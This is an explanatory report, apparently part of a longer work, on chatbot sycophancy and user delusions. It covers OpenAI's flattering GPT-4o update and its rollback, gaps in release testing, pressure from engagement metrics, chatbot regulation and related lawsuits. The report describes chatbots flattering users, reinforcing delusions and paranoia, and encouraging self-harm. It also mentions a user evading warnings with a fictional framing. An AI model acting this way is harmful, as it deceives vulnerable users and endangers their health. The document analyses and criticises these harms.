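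Some invented numbers show how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores an honest correction one point above a flattering answer, while the thumbs data scores it two points below. If the thumbs data makes up 20% of the total reward, the correction still scores 0.4 points higher overall. At 40%, the flattering answer scores 0.2 points higher, although neither signal has changed.

OpenAI checked new versions in four ways. Automated tests measured skills such as mathematics, coding and conversation. Experienced staff talked with the model to see whether anything seemed wrong. Safety tests could block a release, but they mainly covered malicious users and high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide. Finally, a small number of users tried the new version in an A/B test, which compares how people rate and use two versions of a product.

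OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy, but none of the tests OpenAI required before release measured it. Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. In an A/B test, users preferred a candidate version of ChatGPT that staff called HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep conversations going and praised users extravagantly. OpenAI chose HH because of the A/B test results, a decision it later called wrong.

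The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Users complained immediately, and one got ChatGPT to say that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, which reduced much of the flattery at once. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

That version, GG, was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI still made GG the default again because it did not want to lose the version's gains in mathematics, science and coding. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old whose parents are suing OpenAI, died on 11 April, two weeks before HH came out. Allan Brooks began his conversations about mathematics in May, after HH was withdrawn. HH therefore explains neither case. The company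 reversed the sudden increase in flattery that users had noticed, but the level that remained was high enough to do harm.

### What a trial with users can miss

A/B tests are badly suited to finding rare harms. If 0.07% of users show signs of psychosis or mania in a week, a trial with 10,000 people would include about seven of them. If a new model raised that number by half, to ten or eleven, nobody could distinguish the increase from chance. A trial lasting a few days would also end before most delusions had time to develop.

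After the rollback, OpenAI promised to treat sycophancy and similar faults as reasons to block a release, even when A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to its hands-on testers, let some volunteers try new versions early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI also said it would give much more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That should discourage flattery that people soon tire of, but it may miss cases like that of Brooks, who was presumably satisfied for most of three weeks.

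The release of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026 tested the first of these promises. OpenAI released it despite worse results on self-harm, because trials with real users had not shown the same decline. OpenAI again gave live trials more weight than a warning, though these trials at least counted bad replies instead of measuring popularity.

### Engagement against restraint

OpenAI hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that this move was controversial inside the company, which had judged its work by whether the research impressed people. By April 2025, the share of users who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success.

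Researchers who had worked on the month-long study with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested that ChatGPT encourage people in very long sessions to take a break, but OpenAI took up the idea only months later, after reports of severe harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers were unsure how hard to press the product team, and that some colleagues thought the study too small and not rigorous enough. In March 2025, Altman and other leaders received a series of emails from people who said ChatGPT was revealing mysteries of the universe to them, and Altman asked staff to investigate. At that time, the team that searched conversations for misuse was looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for distress.

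Pressure to increase usage returned after OpenAI made ChatGPT safer. In October 2025, the same month OpenAI announced that ChatGPT had become better at handling psychosis and mania, the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange". He told employees that the safer version was not connecting with users and that competition had never been greater. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% before the end of the year.

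OpenAI says it aims for "healthy engagement" and tracks whether people return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful. People do return to useful products, but they also return when they cannot stop, so the company can't use this figure to tell which kind of use it is encouraging. The investigation shows that a popular version had a metric in its favour, while the staff who distrusted that version had no metric to support their concerns. It does not show that anyone at OpenAI wanted users to become deluded.

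Commercial pressure can also discourage flattery, as the public reaction to HH showed, but only when the flattery is obvious. Naveed and Fain's participants were less satisfied with a model that put accuracy first, so a company that follows its users' preferences may remove crude praise but keep the milder agreement that supports a delusion.

### What developers test now

OpenAI said in October 2025 that it would add emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to its standard tests for new models, which already covered suicide and self-harm. The GPT-5.6 results cover all three areas. Since 2025, the reports Anthropic publishes with new models, called system cards, have included automated audits in which one model plays the user and another scores the conversation for behaviours including sycophancy and encouraging a user's delusions. Google assesses its most capable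 models for harmful manipulation, which it treats as a misuse risk.

All three developers now run relevant tests, and two of them test for delusions or related mental states. The developers mainly publish average scores. Outsiders generally can't see the conversations behind a score or learn how often a guardrail interrupts people who are well. The reports also include no follow-up with users to find out whether a safer reply helped them. Each developer chooses its own pass mark.

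### What the law requires

California and New York both regulate companion chatbots. The European Union's AI Act applies more broadly, and China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI in December 2025. The table lists the provisions most relevant to delusions.

| Rule | What triggers a duty | What the company must do | Does it reach general assistants? | Does it reach delusions? |
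|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, Senate Bill 243 | Offering a chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | Disclose that it is AI where people could be misled; prevent suicide and self-harm content; refer users to crisis services; protect known minors | Some of them, probably | No |
| New York, General Business Law, Article 47 | Offering an AI companion that remembers users, asks unprompted emotional questions and discusses personal matters | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind them regularly that it is not human | Only those that fit the definition | No |
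| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort behaviour and are likely to cause significant harm | Keep such a system off the market | Yes | Possibly |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | A system that interacts directly with people | Tell them it is AI, unless this is obvious | Yes | Only the belief that it is human |
| China, draft of December 2025 | A service that simulates a human personality and interacts emotionally | Assess emotions and dependence; intervene in extreme cases; have a person take over when a user threatens suicide; suggest a pause after two hours | Only those that interact emotionally | Not by name |

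California's governor approved *Senate Bill No. 243*, which regulates companion chatbots, in October 2025. Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* explains that operators must publish their procedures for responding to suicidal users and report how many crisis referrals they make, without personal details. The annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention begin in July 2027. People injured by a violation can sue. The law exempts chatbots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical help, but the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims warns that it could still cover some products that weren't designed purely for companionship. ChatGPT could easily be one of them, because it keeps information from past conversations and many users confide in it.

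Legislators have mostly tried to identify dangerous products by their purpose, but a product's purpose is a poor guide to where delusions begin. The founder of the Human Line Project estimates that only about 5% of the conversations in its collection that ended in delusion or psychosis began with someone seeking therapy (Mills Rodrigo, 2026, *We Need to Know More About How AI is Affecting Mental Health*). In a separate set of interviews with nine people who had been through delusional spirals, more than half had first used the chatbot for practical work, as Eugene Torres did.

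The required notices are also a weak defence against delusions. A reminder that the chatbot is an AI helps someone who has mistaken it for a person. It does not contradict a user who thinks the AI is a god or a captive mind, because this user already knows it is an AI. The duties on suicide are important, but they do not apply to a man who joyfully believes he must save the world until he mentions harming himself. A follow-up bill that the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed would add protection for minors, including against sexually explicit material, so it would not fill this gap.

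Article 5 of the EU's AI Act covers techniques that distort behaviour, even if nobody intended that effect. But the techniques must be purposefully manipulative or deceptive, and it is unclear whether this includes sycophancy that a developer produced by accident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers of the most capable models should assess. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the Act.

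The official document that addresses the problem most directly is a December 2025 letter from 42 US attorneys general to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and other companies about "sycophantic and delusional outputs". The attorneys general asked for safety tests before release, independent auditors who could publish without the company's approval, and a system to notify users whom a chatbot had exposed to harmful replies. The letter covers general assistants, and adults as well as children. It creates no new duties and relies on their view that state laws already forbid much of this conduct.

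The Federal Trade Commission opened a narrower inquiry in September 2025. It ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they test and monitor companion chatbots, especially for their effects on children and teenagers. The orders did not require any guardrails.

### Raine v. OpenAI

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged their son Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his family. They also allege that the company's monitoring system repeatedly flagged his messages but nobody acted. OpenAI denies responsibility. It says that Adam had suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT, that ChatGPT directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he got around its warnings by claiming to be writing about a character.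 If he did, he used the same exception that lets novelists work without those warnings.

The case has moved slowly and is still pending. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) combined it with 11 others for joint management and paused them all until a new judge took over. OpenAI had supported combining the cases, and Raine had opposed it. By August, a judge had approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

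### Lawsuits about delusions

Several of the combined cases, including Brooks's, concern delusions. Another involves Stein-Erik Soelberg, the 56-year-old in the Wall Street Journal story, who killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his paranoia and told him he was a warrior with a divine purpose. Fortune (2025) reported that this was the first suit to link a chatbot to a homicide. The suit asks the court to order OpenAI to install safeguards. If the estate won that order, a judge would decide what a guardrail against delusions has to do.

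Soelberg's own estate has sued separately in federal court. OpenAI argued that the two cases duplicated each other, but in April 2026 the judge let both continue, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether GPT-4o caused the mother's death by encouraging delusions is a different question from whether it caused the son's that way. He did not rule on whether either claim is true.

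More suits followed in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents the plaintiffs, says that ChatGPT drove Mariah Hill and Garrett Works into psychosis over several months. Hill wanted to communicate with someone who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information. If the allegations are accurate, Works trusted ChatGPT much as Eliot expects people to trust AGI, as an oracle.

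Some lawsuits concern harmful beliefs that are not delusions. Wan Bowen, a former Amazon engineer with epilepsy, asked ChatGPT in January 2026 about reducing her medication. Her parents allege that GPT-4o gave her a schedule for stopping it in about 25 days and sometimes encouraged her not to tell her doctors. According to a New York Times review of her chats, described in City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*, she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times. She died around 12 February. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from the consumer version of ChatGPT the next day, more than nine months after it withdrew HH. The company called the case heartbreaking and said its newer models are better at recognising when someone may need urgent care.

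State governments are also suing OpenAI. Florida sued in June 2026, and eight more states filed separate but coordinated suits on 14 October. According to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), the main charge is that OpenAI falsely advertised harmful products as safe. The complaints list encouraging paranoia and delusions among the harms, and cite sycophancy as evidence that the company manipulated users to keep them engaged. Oregon sued in November for at least $2 billion, in a case that concentrates on children and suicide, according to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026).

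States can sue the makers of general assistants under existing advertising law, without waiting for a new statute. But a company that says little about safety makes fewer claims that a court could find false, so these suits could discourage the candour OpenAI showed about the GPT-4o update.

The plaintiffs still have to overcome several legal objections. *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a service, while the strictest rules on defective design apply to products. *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (National Law Review, 2026) notes two more open questions: whether the right to free speech protects a chatbot's replies, and whether Section 230 covers them. Section 230 shields websites from liability for what their users post, but a chatbot writes its own replies, so the comparison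 with a website is doubtful.

Plaintiffs must also show that the chatbot caused the harm. Psychiatrists have not settled whether chatbots cause such harm even in general, but a court has to decide only whether it is more likely than not that one did in a particular case. Courts can also compel a company to hand over chat logs and internal messages that researchers never see, so the suits may produce some of the best evidence about causation, whoever wins.

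A separate group of lawsuits, over a mass shooting in Canada, concerns whether OpenAI should have warned the authorities about a user. The company replied in November 2026 that it should not have the same duty as a psychotherapist who hears a credible threat (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). This argument has some merit, because a therapist knows the patient, while a classifier has only text and most of its flags will be wrong. The argument is weaker once an employee has read the conversation and found a specific threat.

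### Independent audits and access to data

An early version of California's law would have required regular outside audits, with a summary on the company's website, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The final law replaced the audits with a weaker requirement, annual reports that contain the company's own figures and cover only suicide. The attorneys general asked for audits again two months later.

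The GPT-4o update makes a good case for outside audits. OpenAI's tests didn't measure sycophancy, which a competitor had tested for three years earlier, and an outside auditor would probably have asked why. An auditor also has no daily user target to meet. To assess the risk of delusions, an audit would have to examine the finished product, with its memory, routers and filters, over conversations much longer than most tests use. It should also include users who are mentally well.

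Tests before release cannot show how many people are harmed afterwards. US drug makers must report serious side effects to a regulator, but no such rule covers delusions linked to chatbots. Researchers depend on chat logs that people donate, and the Human Line Project had collected almost 450 accounts by June 2026. Mills Rodrigo blames much of this gap in knowledge on deliberate secrecy by chatbot companies.

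Companies object that sharing conversations would invade users' privacy. OpenAI made this argument when the New York Times sought 20 million ChatGPT conversations as evidence in a copyright case, and the court ordered the company to hand them over with identifying details removed. Removing names protects users less in conversations about delusions, which are full of details about relatives, employers and medical history. A safer arrangement would let approved researchers run agreed analyses on the company's computers and take away only the totals. They could learn, for example, whether users who receive a warning write less about the belief over the next month, without reading anyone's messages.

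Keeping test questions secret is easier to defend, as with K-Bench. This supports having an outsider hold the questions, but it doesn't justify companies writing and marking their own tests.

### Models that anyone can download

All of this assumes that a company still controls its model. OpenAI could replace HH for every ChatGPT user in about a day. A developer that publishes a model for download can release a better version, but it cannot recall existing copies and does not see their users' conversations. Anyone with a copy can also remove its guardrails.

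California's law partly covers this, because its duties apply to anyone who offers a companion chatbot to the public, including a business that builds one on another company's model. The duties do not help people who run a model at home, because there is no operator to publish a protocol or refer them to a crisis line. These users are probably few compared with ChatGPT's, and most need some technical skill. But people who miss a warmer, more agreeable chatbot have a strong reason to learn that skill or to find an app that does the setup for them.
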